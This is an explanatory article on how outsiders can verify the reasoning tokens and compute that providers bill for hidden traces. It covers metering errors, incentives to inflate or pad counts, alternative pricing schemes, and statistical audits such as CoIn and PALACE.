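# Verifying how much compute reasoning models use

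## What a token count measures and what it leaves out

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working, called the reasoning trace, can be a few words or as long as a short novel, depending on the request. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 models all work this way. Providers, the companies that run these models, charge for both the trace and the answer by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not show customers the raw trace, so customers pay for trace tokens that only the provider has counted.

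An outsider may want to check the compute behind an answer, meaning the arithmetic operations that the request caused. This involves finding out whether the reported token count is true, how much computation and energy those tokens used, and whether the extra thinking was worth it. An accurate token count doesn't answer the other two questions. A provider can report its tokens exactly while running a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. It can also run the right model and count honestly, but let the model generate ten thousand tokens for a sum that needed fifty.

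### How a trace gets its length

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same loop produces both the reasoning trace and the answer. Training teaches the model to write the trace first, end it with a special marker, and then write the answer the customer sees. The trace ends when the software draws the marker or the output reaches a cap, so its length isn't fixed in advance.

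Harder questions tend to produce longer traces. OpenAI's developer guide gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. The count can vary even more within one narrow task. In *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Ben_B (2026) posted logs from a site where language models play chess against each other, with each request asking for a single move. GPT-5.6 Terra used 11 reasoning tokens for the move e2e4, a standard opening, and 21,064 for d1d4 in another position.

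The token count also depends on chance, because the software draws tokens at random and the same prompt sent twice gives two different traces. An early token that starts a second approach to the problem can add thousands more tokens, and a lucky first guess can avoid them. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on auditing these services, counts this randomness among the main obstacles to an audit, since there is no single correct length to compare a bill with.

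Customers can push the length up or down with an effort setting, but the setting doesn't guarantee a particular length. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a developer guide from July 2026, describes effort as "soft guidance", and at the lower levels Claude may skip thinking altogether on an easy request. Only a separate cap on total output is a strict limit.

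### What providers show and what they charge for

The provider returns a usage record with each answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, for a school problem about a ship and a current. It lists 130 prompt tokens and 2,950 completion tokens, of which 2,624 are reasoning tokens and the remaining 326 are the answer. The customer can count the answer tokens but has to trust the provider's count of the reasoning tokens, which make up 89% of the output.

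That was a fairly mild case. Sun and colleagues measured the average ratio of reasoning tokens to answer tokens for four OpenAI models and found it was about 25 for o3 and o4-mini, 39 for o1 and 46 for o3-mini. The sample records in current documentation also consist mostly of reasoning tokens, but companies choose them to illustrate a format, so they aren't evidence of typical use. The example in OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* (June 2026 copy) has 1,024 reasoning tokens out of 1,186 output tokens, and Anthropic's has 312 out of 348.

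In late 2026, the providers have similar policies. OpenAI does not return the raw trace, provides a summary only on request, and bills the whole trace at the output rate. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning either. The newer models return no reasoning text by default, but customers can request a summary written by a different model. Anthropic charges for the full trace whether or not they request one. It returns an encrypted copy of the trace, which customers can send back in later turns but cannot read. Google also offers summaries of Gemini's thoughts, while its thinking levels and budgets apply to the raw thoughts. Its 2025 documentation, which Wang and colleagues quote, based the price of a response on the sum of output tokens and thinking tokens.

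Providers have reasons other than billing for hiding the trace. Sun and colleagues note that raw traces are long and full of dead ends, that competitors could use them to copy a model, and that attackers could use them to get around its safeguards. Sun and colleagues assume that providers will not publish traces, and most audit methods in this field rest on the same assumption.

These rules can lead to charges that customers don't expect. OpenAI warns that if a trace uses up the whole output cap, the customer may pay for the reasoning and get no visible answer. It suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out. Switching models can also add a charge for reasoning, even if the request stays the same. According to *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business AWS, which resells Claude, a request with no thinking setting runs without thinking on Claude Sonnet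 4.6 but with thinking, which the customer pays for, on Claude Sonnet 5.

The same reasoning token can also be charged for more than once. Recent Claude models keep the thinking from earlier turns in the conversation, and Anthropic charges for it again as input. *Steering thinking* includes the output of a test script in which the first request had 15 uncached input tokens and produced 1,033 output tokens. The second request had 1,062 uncached input tokens, which is the 15 plus the 1,033 plus 14 for the new question. Adding up "tokens used" over a long conversation therefore counts some of the text many times.

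The reported count doesn't always match even the visible text. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a greeting and got "Hello, world!", which is four tokens by OpenAI's counting software. The record listed 214 completion tokens, 192 of them for reasoning, which leaves 22 for the answer. The extra 18 may be what OpenAI's guide calls "non-visible formatting tokens", but a customer can't count those either. Sometimes the breakdown is wrong. Another post, *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, shows a response from an open-weight model on Google's cloud that includes its reasoning text but has a reasoning count of zero.

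### When a count goes wrong

The chess logs seem to contain a large overcount. For the move d1d4, the usage record listed 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens, although the visible answer was only four characters long. Ben_B was billed for the output tokens, which came to about $320 for two GPT-5.6 models over two days. The reasoning tokens and visible answers would have come to about $36.

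Ben_B and a second user worked out a formula that fits. GPT-5.6 returns its reasoning in items of roughly 512 tokens. If the meter adds the *running total* each time an item ends, when it should add only the new tokens, then a completed response with R reasoning tokens in k equal items gets a reported count of about

R × (k + 3) / 2, plus the visible answer.

For the worst call, with 41 items, the formula gives 463,408, within 1% of the reported figure. The second user then ran a fresh request with 3,624 reasoning tokens in 7 items and a four-character answer. The formula predicts 18,124, exactly the number recorded. The overcharge grows with the square of the trace length. Another customer, in *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, reported a charge for 16 million output tokens on a query whose reasoning had stopped at 128,000. This also fits the formula, since 128,000 tokens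 make 250 items, and re-adding the running total 250 times gives 16.06 million.

Customers reported these figures themselves. By the start of August 2026, OpenAI's staff had escalated the matter to a support team but had not posted an explanation in the thread. It would still take a lot to convince me that the tokens were real.

One of the second user's runs stopped because it had hit a cap of 16,384 tokens, but its record listed 273,250 output tokens, so the two numbers cannot both be right. Timing also suggests that the output counts are too high. At 466,818 tokens, the worst call would have run at about 2,000 tokens per second, while all of Ben_B's GPT-5.6 calls ran at between 60 and 92 tokens per second based on the reasoning counts.

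The fault came to light because two numbers from the same provider did not match. If OpenAI's systems had inflated the reasoning count along with the total, the record would have looked consistent, and only the timing would have seemed odd. Nothing in the thread suggests the error was intentional, and metering errors can also favour the customer. According to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026), OpenAI admitted in November that it had undercounted most subscribers' use of GPT-6.2 in launch week. After the correction, subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on the Astra model and 25% faster on Sol. OpenAI did not charge them for the difference.

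### From tokens to compute

Suppose the count is right. It still isn't a measure of work. A model's parameters are the numbers that training has set, and to produce one token the hardware multiplies each parameter in use by some value and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, and so a standard approximation:

compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The estimate counts only active parameters because many large models send each token through only a small part of the network. With 17 billion active parameters, 10,000 tokens take 2 × 17 billion × 10,000, or about 3.4 × 10^14 operations. With 100 billion, they take 2 × 10^15. The usage records for these two requests would be identical, even though the second required almost six times as many operations. Providers generally don't publish the active parameter counts of their leading closed models, so outsiders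 usually can't make even this estimate.

The approximation also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each new token to all the tokens before it. The computation this takes grows with the length of the text. In a plain design, it adds about 4 × layers × width × context length operations per token, where width is the number of values that represent each token. In a hypothetical model with 80 layers, a width of 10,000 and roughly 100 billion parameters, attention adds about 8% to the computation needed to write 10,000 tokens after a short prompt. After a 200,000-token prompt, writing the same 10,000 tokens takes about 8.6 × 10^15 operations, more than four times what the approximation gives. Many recent models use forms of attention that need less computation, so the real increase is often smaller, but outsiders rarely know by how much.

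Reading the long prompt takes far more computation than writing the answer. By the simple rule, its 200,000 tokens require 4 × 10^16 operations. A provider can skip nearly all of that if it has stored (cached) the intermediate results from an earlier request. In Anthropic's test script, the second request read 3,546 prompt tokens from the cache. The third request changed the effort setting, and the system had to process the same 3,546 tokens again. Usage records list cached tokens separately.

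A token count doesn't capture the extra computation in speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass to determine which to keep. If the draft has four tokens and two are kept, the pass yields three tokens, because the large model adds one of its own. But the large model has done the arithmetic for five positions. The customer gets the answer sooner, while the hardware does more operations per token. Batching, where one machine serves many customers at once, leaves the operations per token about the same, but each fetch of the parameters from memory serves the whole batch, so each token takes a smaller share of the machine's time and energy.

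A token count may also leave out work that never reaches the customer. A provider might route a request to a smaller model, or run eight attempts in parallel and return the best. The provider decides whether the count includes the seven discarded attempts. In the "pro" mode of its recent models, OpenAI adds up the model work behind the final answer and bills those tokens at the standard rate. Some older products had a higher price per token instead. Sun and colleagues list o1-pro at $600 per million tokens, against $60 for o1. A provider can use a higher price to charge for extra work that the count omits, but nobody can tell from the price how much extra work there was.

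Price is a poor guide to compute. At the rates in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, 10,000 output tokens cost 50 cents on standard terms, 25 cents in a batch job that can wait, a dollar in fast mode, and 75 cents if the prompt is longer than 272,000 tokens. Prices also change for commercial reasons. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, which doesn't show that the compute per token fell by as much. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked the cut to competition with Anthropic for customers who had become more interested in price.

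### Whether the thinking was worth it

Even a perfect measurement of compute leaves open whether the model should have stopped earlier. The usual way to pose this comes from work on metareasoning, the study of how a reasoner with limited time should spend it. The value of computation is the expected gain from further thinking minus the cost of that thinking:

value of computation = (expected quality after more thinking − expected quality now) − λ × extra compute

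Here λ is the amount of answer quality a model gives up to save one unit of compute. Thinking is worth continuing as long as the value is above zero.

In an invented example, quality is the chance of a correct answer and λ is a penalty of 2 percentage points per 1,000 tokens. The first 1,000 tokens raise the chance from 50% to 70%, and the next 1,000 raise it to 75%. Both gains exceed the penalty. A third 1,000 raise it only to 76%, a gain of 1 point for a penalty of 2, so the model should stop at 2,000 tokens. If λ were half a point, the third 1,000 tokens would be worth using.

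The right length for a trace therefore depends on λ, the weight given to saving compute, and people will disagree about that weight. A customer checking a bridge design may accept a thousand extra tokens to gain a tenth of a point, while a regulator worried about electricity may not. The provider has its own costs and its own revenue from each token. An outsider can't infer λ from a trace's length alone, since a long trace may result from a low λ or from a hard question.

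### Overcharging, substitution and waste

Sun and colleagues sort the ways a provider could shortchange its customers under two headings, quantity inflation and quality downgrade. For tokens alone, their account of the extra profit comes down to

extra profit = (reported tokens × unit cost of the promised model) − (actual tokens × unit cost of the model used)

The formula leaves out the normal profit margin, so an honest provider, whose numbers are the same on both sides, gains zero. Suppose the true count is 10,000 tokens. Reporting 12,000 gains the provider the cost of 2,000 tokens. Secretly serving a model that costs half as much to run gains it the equivalent of 5,000, and an audit of the token count would miss this more profitable fraud because the count is accurate. Services that coordinate several models and outside tools have more room for both frauds, since a provider can pad the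 number of calls or replace a live web search with something cheaper.

Token count inflation can be crude or subtle. In what Sun and colleagues call naive inflation, the provider reports more tokens than the model generated. In adaptive inflation, the provider lengthens the trace with repeated steps, filler, or a hidden instruction such as "think as many steps as you can". With the hidden instruction, the count is accurate because the model generates every billed token and the hardware does the computation, but the customer has paid for thinking that did nothing to improve the answer.

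Padding and honest overthinking can produce identical traces, token for token. An honest provider's model may have learned to check a simple sum five times because training didn't penalize long traces. Telling padding from overthinking requires evidence of what the provider did, such as the hidden instructions it added or the way it trained the model, and a usage record contains neither.

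## How pricing gives providers reasons to misreport or to overspend

Charging by the token can reward a provider for reporting tokens that the model never generated, and for generating tokens that the answer didn't need. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party takes actions that another party pays for but can't observe. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use mathematical models to show when either practice would be profitable, but the models don't show whether any provider does it.

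### One answer, several token counts

Even text that the customer can see has no single token count. A model's vocabulary contains whole words, fragments of words and single characters, so the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICML 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for an answer that looks the same.

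A customer can catch crude overcounting by running the provider's published tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and comparing its count with the billed count. But models sometimes generate unusual splits, so a small mismatch is weak evidence of overcounting. A provider could also publish a different tokenizer from the one it uses.

In the paper's model, the provider's profit on one answer is

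profit = price of the reported tokens − cost of generating the actual tokens − cost of any misreporting

When a provider charges a fixed price per token, every extra token it reports adds that token's full price to its profit, because reporting more tokens doesn't change the cost of generating the answer. At $10 per million tokens, reporting a 1,000-token answer as 1,200 tokens raises the charge from 1 cent to 1.2 cents.

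One possible safeguard is to make providers publish the model's probability for each reported token, so that customers can spot splits the model would almost never produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method solves every case. But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest one. Using a shortcut, the researchers overcharged by up to 11.2% in tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, with 600 prompts from a public chatbot site and loose settings that let the model draw fairly unlikely tokens. Tighter settings reduced the figure to 1.8% and then to 0.28%. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of the extra computation for a wide range of profit margins, so overcharging can be profitable even with this disclosure, although the gain can be tiny.

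### Charging by the character

The paper's remedy is to charge by the character. "Damascus" then costs the same eight characters however the provider splits it.

The researchers also proved that no other remedy of this type works. Suppose the price of an answer is the sum of separate prices for its tokens. Then a provider can never gain by misreporting the split if, and only if,

price of the answer = sum over all characters of (number of times the character appears × price of that character)

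If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, a provider whose model generated the cheaper split would gain by reporting the more expensive one. Removing this incentive therefore requires all splits of a text to cost the same. One possible split is into single characters, because the vocabulary contains each of them, so the price of any text must equal the total price of its characters. If every character costs the same, the only option is a flat rate per character. A flat rate per token leaves an incentive to misreport if some tokens are longer than one character.

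The theorem assumes that the price of an output is the sum of its tokens' prices, that every character is also a token, and that the provider misreports only how the text is split into tokens, not the text itself. The last assumption is a problem for reasoning models because customers can't count the characters in a trace they can't see. A provider could report 40,000 characters for a 30,000-character trace as easily as it could inflate a token count. For the ship problem in the previous section, 89% of the output was hidden, so the remedy would have protected only the other 11%. The remedy would help more if an auditor could see the trace, since the auditor could count the characters without finding out how the model had split them. Even then, as the paper acknowledges, a provider could make the model more verbose.

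Charging per character would also put some risk on providers, because their costs would still depend on tokens. They could keep the same average margin by multiplying the old token price by the average number of tokens per character. In tests with Llama-3.2-1B, a provider that had a 20% margin under token pricing would still have made a profit on 92.4% of answers. The losses came from text with few characters per token, such as answers in languages other than English. The conference summary of *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* presents the change as a benefit to speakers of those languages, who currently pay for more tokens than English speakers do.

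### When extra thinking is profitable

A provider that counts honestly can still choose how much its model thinks. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example of two providers that both charge 25% above cost. The first can answer a set of questions with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or 90% at a cost of $1. The second can reach 50% at a cost of $0.50, or 95% at a cost of $10. The customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

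The first provider offers the better deal in either mode, so it wins the customer regardless. It earns about 6 cents in the cheap mode and 25 cents in the expensive mode, so it picks the expensive one. But the extra 20 points of accuracy are worth only 40 cents to the customer and cost 75 cents to produce, so the combined gain to customer and provider falls from $1.15 to $0.80.

If customers always take the best deal, the leading provider uses as much compute as it can while still beating the best offer its rivals could make. Competition limits this waste, but a provider far ahead of its rivals can still waste a lot.

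The researchers also simulated markets using real models on school maths problems. In one, nine small models without reasoning training could each generate up to 64 answers and return the best. The market settled with a combined gain 16% below its maximum. With three small reasoning models, the loss was about 0.6%, but this is limited reassurance because the researchers couldn't control how long these models thought. They generated 32 outputs per question and sorted them into five groups by length, so the highest compute level was only the longest group of each model's ordinary outputs. A provider that can train its model to think longer has more room to overspend.

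The theory, however, assumes that more compute always brings more profit. When a provider's hardware is full, padding one customer's trace gains the provider little, because it could have sold that capacity to another customer at the same price. Reporting tokens that the model never generated is still profitable, because it takes up no capacity.

### One request under four pricing schemes

Other ways of charging create different incentives. In an invented example, a customer wants a model to fix a bug, and a working fix is worth $1 to them. A short trace of 2,000 tokens has a 60% chance of producing a working fix, a medium trace of 10,000 tokens has 80%, and a long trace of 30,000 tokens has 82%. Generating 1,000 tokens costs the provider half a cent, so the three traces cost 1, 5 and 15 cents.

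The medium trace gives the two sides the largest combined gain, because going from short to medium adds 20 cents of expected value for 4 cents of cost, while going from medium to long adds 2 cents for 10. The table shows the provider's expected profit on the request, in cents.

| Pricing scheme | What the customer pays | Short | Medium | Long | Most profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | 1 cent per 1,000 tokens | 1 | 5 | 15 | Long |
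| Flat subscription | Nothing extra for this request | −1 | −5 | −15 | Short |
| Per solved task | 40 cents if the fix works | 23 | 27 | 17.8 | Medium |
| Fixed effort tier | 8 cents for "medium" effort | 7 | 3 | −7 | Short |

With a price per token, the provider's most profitable honest option is to generate the long trace. It would make even more, 25 cents, by generating the medium trace and falsely reporting it as 30,000 tokens.

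Under a flat subscription, each token adds to the provider's costs but not to its revenue. The provider therefore has a reason to lower the default effort, route requests to a smaller model, or train with a length penalty, which reduces the training reward for longer outputs. Customers who get too many bad fixes may cancel, which limits how much the provider can cut. Many subscriptions also cap usage, and then overcounting becomes profitable again, because customers reach their limits sooner and the provider serves fewer requests for the same fee. Credits can make overcounting hard to notice. Sun and colleagues list a 2025 plan from the agent service Manus that offered 1,900 credits for $19 a month, enough for two or three complex tasks. They note that users of such plans can rarely work out what a single task cost.

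Charging per solved task comes closest to rewarding the right amount of thinking, if the fee is reasonable. In this example, the medium trace is the most profitable at any fee between 20 cents and $5, and the short one is more profitable below 20 cents. The provider gains nothing by inflating the token count, since tokens don't affect the bill. Deciding what counts as solved is difficult, though. Software often comes with automated tests, but a legal memo doesn't. A provider could also turn away hard tasks or aim to pass the test without fixing the problem. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* also mentions a pay-for-performance scheme that Saig and colleagues designed to stop providers from secretly using cheaper models.

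A fixed price for an effort tier gives the provider a reason to do less reasoning than it advertises. The customer in the example pays for medium effort, but the provider makes more than twice as much by generating the short trace, and the customer can't see the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic today charge by the token at every effort setting instead, so their incentives are those of token pricing, except that the customer has some influence over the length of the trace.

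### Letting providers bid

An auction can replace a fee that someone has to set. In the design from *Test-Time Compute Games*, each provider bids a price and an expected quality, and the platform picks the bid with the highest quality minus price, measuring both in dollars. The customer then pays

payment = quality of the winning bid − (quality − price) of the second-best bid

The formula doesn't include the winning provider's own price, so the provider can't raise its payment by asking for more. Its best strategy is to choose the compute level with the greatest value minus cost and bid its true cost.

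In the two-provider example, the first provider would now choose the cheap mode, which removes the waste. But the customer would pay $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90 and keep 50 cents of value, slightly less than the 55 cents under token pricing. The leading provider keeps the gain because its only rival is so weak. Competition was closer in the simulated markets, and customers got 29% more value in the market without reasoning models and 2.8% more in the market with them.

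In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) extend the idea to a stream of similar requests. Their platform grades each answer, learns which providers meet a quality threshold, and increasingly sends requests to the cheapest of them. The payment doesn't depend on a token count, so a provider would gain nothing by inflating it. The design needs many requests of the same kind and reliable grading. The researchers found that users may pay more than they do now when one provider has a large cost advantage.

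*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) takes a similar approach to dishonest providers and proves that, in a simplified version of its auction, no seller can do better than by reporting truthfully. Rontogiannis and colleagues also cite a mechanism by Cao and colleagues (2026) that discourages providers from misstating their models' abilities or manipulating token bills. All of these auctions require customers to trust the platform and its grading. *Test-Time Compute Games* also warns that bidders could collude.

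### Reputation, competition and contracts

A large provider that misreported usage would be taking a risk, because it would break its own terms of service and a single employee with access to the billing code could expose it. Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that companies have broken rules before when the incentive was strong enough, as carmakers did when they falsified emissions data. They add that the market increasingly includes small providers with less reputation to lose. This second point seems stronger, and it suggests looking harder at little-known resellers than at the companies that build the models.

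Competition can make the problem worse. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, and a rival with the same model charges $8 but reports 25% more tokens than it used. Both earn the same from each answer, but the rival looks 20% cheaper and attracts more customers. This works only while customers compare token prices. If they run the same jobs on both services and compare the total bills, they will find no saving, although this may take many runs with reasoning models because trace lengths vary widely by chance.

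A contract can prohibit false counts, but the customer still has to prove a breach, and the provider holds the evidence. Padding is harder to prohibit because the model does generate the tokens, and the provider can argue that longer answers are better. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts any undisclosed step that lengthens billable output as inflation, whatever the provider's stated reason. Under a contract that used this definition, the customer would have to prove only that the provider took such a step without disclosing it.

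### Documented overbilling

An incentive to overcharge isn't evidence of fraud. Customers and researchers have documented several billing gaps but haven't shown that any was deliberate. One example is the gap in the GPT-5.6 chess logs discussed in the previous section, and its pattern fits a metering fault.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, checked what ten anonymous resellers billed for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without a reasoning trace. Eight resellers charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied, as did OpenAI's own service. The other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%, and the second of these billed $11.09 instead of $6.81. Both reported about as many tokens as the other resellers, so the excess came from the price they applied.

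This check uses the reseller's reported token count without verifying it. One of the eight that passed reported 365,097 output tokens, while OpenAI's service reported 201,060 for a nearly identical amount of input. Longer answers, a different model or an inflated count could each explain the gap.

Chen and colleagues looked for padding at 15 third-party services that sell access to GPT models and flagged seven. They stress that a flag doesn't prove intent or misconduct. All seven advertised GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, while all four services that advertised GPT-4o mini passed, so the audit may have detected a trait of the newer models rather than padding. But three other services that advertised the newer models also passed, which makes that explanation less certain.

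## Statistical audits of hidden token counts

Customers can count the tokens in a visible answer with the provider's published tokenizer, but not those in a hidden reasoning trace. Researchers proposed three statistical audits of token counts in 2025. In CoIn, an auditor checks random samples from a disguised copy of the trace. In PALACE, a small model predicts how long the trace should have been. A sequential test adds up small discrepancies over many answers, but works only on text the auditor can read. The researchers tested all three on simulated providers, so the detection rates are for inflated counts they created themselves.

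### CoIn: sampling a committed trace

*CoIn*, short for "Counting the Invisible" (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes an audit involving a provider, a user and an auditor whom both trust. The auditor has the prompt, the answer and the reported token counts, but not the trace.

The provider first cuts the trace into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It then runs an embedding model on every block and every token, which turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The auditor chooses the embedding model so that the provider can't pick one that works in its favor. Each token's fingerprint consists of its own numbers joined to those of its block.

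The provider then arranges the fingerprints in a Merkle tree using a hash function, which turns any data into a short string that changes if the data changes. The provider hashes each fingerprint, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. The provider sends this last hash, called the root, to the auditor. The root is a commitment, which means it fixes all the fingerprints in advance without revealing them.

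A user who requests an audit picks a block and some of its tokens at random. For each token, the provider reveals the fingerprint and the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root, and the auditor recomputes the root from them. If the result doesn't match the commitment, the fingerprint wasn't in the original tree. The ship problem in the first section had 2,624 reasoning tokens, so the provider would pad the tree to 4,096 entries, the next power of two. Each check would then need 12 neighbouring hashes, because 2^12 = 4,096.

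Random checks work well for detecting a billed count larger than the committed trace. Suppose a provider bills for 4,000 tokens but has committed to only 3,000. Each check has a one in four chance of landing on a missing token, so ten checks will find at least one 94% of the time.

The tree doesn't reveal whether the committed tokens are real reasoning or filler. For this, CoIn uses two small neural networks called matching heads. One compares the sampled tokens with their block, and the other compares the block with the final answer. Each takes two embeddings, a and b, and computes a score between 0 and 1 from the list

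[a, b, a − b, a × b, cosine similarity of a and b]

Here a × b multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry, and the cosine similarity measures how closely their directions match. A low score suggests that the two texts are only weakly related.

An audit starts by checking 30% of the blocks and 10% of the tokens in each. A verifier, which is either a fixed threshold or another small network, then accepts or rejects the trace based on the scores so far. After a rejection, the user picks another block at random and the auditor checks it. CoIn flags the provider only if the verifier still rejects the trace after the auditor has checked every block. Honest and dishonest providers alike therefore get several chances to pass.

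Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from early 2025, for questions in medicine, coding, maths and general reasoning. They added filler that ranged from random tokens to real reasoning about other questions. When the added tokens came to three times the original trace, the version with a trained verifier detected 94.7% of inflated traces on average. When 10% of the tokens were fake, CoIn detected 40.1%.

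The researchers acknowledge this weakness but argue that a provider has less to gain from a small inflation. The gain on one response is small, but a provider that should earn $1 billion a year from reasoning tokens would gain $100 million by inflating every count by 10%. Repeated audits would make small inflations easier to detect. If honest traces failed 10% of the time and inflated ones 40%, 50 audits would produce on average 5 failures for an honest provider and 20 for a dishonest one. The auditor would need to know how often honest traces fail, which may differ between models and kinds of question.

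The checks sometimes reject honest traces. The block-to-answer check passed 87.9% of clean blocks, wrongly rejecting about one in eight, and the token-to-block check passed 82.9%. If errors in different blocks were independent, an honest trace with five sampled blocks would have a 48% chance of failing the block-to-answer check at least once. The verifier therefore has to weigh the scores together.

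Some of these errors would be hard to remove with better training, because real traces contain dead ends. Sun and colleagues gave a large language model the text of the blocks that the block-to-answer check had misjudged. The model also misjudged 36.7% of the genuine ones, which suggests that parts of the real reasoning had no clear connection to the answer. A dead end still takes as much computation as a useful step, and an honest provider will charge for both.

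A wrongly flagged provider may have to reveal the trace to clear itself. Even a successful audit reveals some information about the trace. With 256-token blocks and the threshold verifier, the auditor received, on average, the embeddings of 38% of an honest trace's blocks and fewer than 4% of its tokens. When the researchers tried to reconstruct blocks from this material, they recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. A provider that hides its traces to stop competitors from copying its model might object to revealing that much.

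### PALACE: predicting the length

CoIn needs the provider's help with every audit, while PALACE, a later system by Wang and colleagues, needs it only at the start, when the provider releases a sample of prompts, traces and answers. Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on CoIn, write that hashes offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process and can choose what to expose.

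PALACE uses a small language model, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, as the auditor. Its input is a problem, the answer, and the length of each in tokens. It writes up to 1,024 tokens of its own reasoning and then estimates the length of the hidden trace. During training, it made several guesses per problem, and each guess earned

reward = 1 − |guess − true length| / true length

with a minimum of zero. Training then made guesses with above-average rewards more likely. Wang and colleagues trained separate versions for different subjects, and a small classifier picks the version to use for each prompt.

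In an audit, PALACE puts a tolerance range around each prediction and flags a response if the reported count falls outside it. The evidence against a provider is a high share of flagged responses, or a large gap between the predicted and reported totals.

The paper highlights a case in which the auditor was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. For maths problems, 63.81% of its predictions were within 33% of the true length. The table shows the same model's results for all four subjects, again on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's output.

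| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the truth | Average error per trace | Error in the total for the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.40% | 18.43% | 4.80% |
| Maths | 63.81% | 36.48% | 6.72% |
| Coding | 58.39% | 48.46% | 7.75% |
| Medical | 59.71% | 33.60% | 16.68% |

These predictions are too rough to check a single bill. If an auditor flagged every maths response for which the prediction missed the reported count by more than 33%, they would flag 36% of honestly reported responses.

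The high score for general questions is partly due to how little their traces vary in length. About 60% of these traces had between 500 and 1,100 tokens, so an auditor who always guessed 800 would be within 33% of the true count for roughly half of them. For maths, the middle 60% ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens.

Estimates of the total token count are more accurate than estimates for individual traces because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. For maths, the average error was 36% per trace, but the error in the total for the dataset was only 7%. The medical predictions had a slightly smaller average error per trace but a 17% error in the total, so their errors must have been more one-sided. Accuracy also depends on the auditor model. With Llama-3.2-1B, the error in the total was 39% for coding questions and 56% for medical ones.

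An auditing model can estimate the total accurately while predicting individual trace lengths poorly. Wang and colleagues trained a simple network that used only the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Only 27% of its maths predictions were within 33% of the truth, but its total was off by 2.24%, a smaller error than PALACE's. They suggest that it had memorized the typical lengths in the dataset. Such a model would be little help to a customer whose questions were unusually hard, and PALACE's totals could have the same problem to a lesser degree.

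The reward may also push PALACE towards low guesses. Suppose a problem is equally likely to produce a trace of 2,000 or 6,000 tokens. A guess of 2,000 earns an average reward of 0.67, a guess of 6,000 earns 0.5, and a guess of 4,000, the true average, earns only 0.33. A model trained on this reward would learn to guess 2,000. If the auditor added up many such guesses, an honest provider would seem to report twice as many tokens as it should. Real problems are less extreme, but the reward favours low guesses whenever the length is uncertain.

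### A sequential test for visible text

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) addresses the problem, described in the previous section, that the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. The auditor can read the whole output and knows the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. The provider reports how it split the text, and the auditor tests whether the reported splits contain too many tokens on average.

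For each output, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. To do this, the auditor runs the model again but blocks every token that would lead to different text, which produces one possible split. Blocking tokens distorts the model's probabilities, so the auditor gives each split a weight that corrects for this. The auditor repeats the process about seven times per output and combines the results into an estimate that is right on average. The deviation is then

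E = reported tokens − estimated tokens

An honest provider's deviations will sometimes be positive and sometimes negative, but will average zero. The auditor keeps a running score M, which starts at 1 and changes after each output:

new M = old M × (1 + λ × E)

In this formula, λ is a small positive number that determines how strongly each deviation affects the score. (It is unrelated to the compute price in the first section, also written λ.) The auditor flags the provider when M exceeds 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false accusation. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

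The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the provider overcounts. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair, and the gambler's expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it, which makes the score a martingale. A gambler in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every output and stop at any time, whereas repeated checks with an ordinary statistical test would make a false alarm increasingly likely. The guarantee requires λ to be small enough that M never becomes negative.

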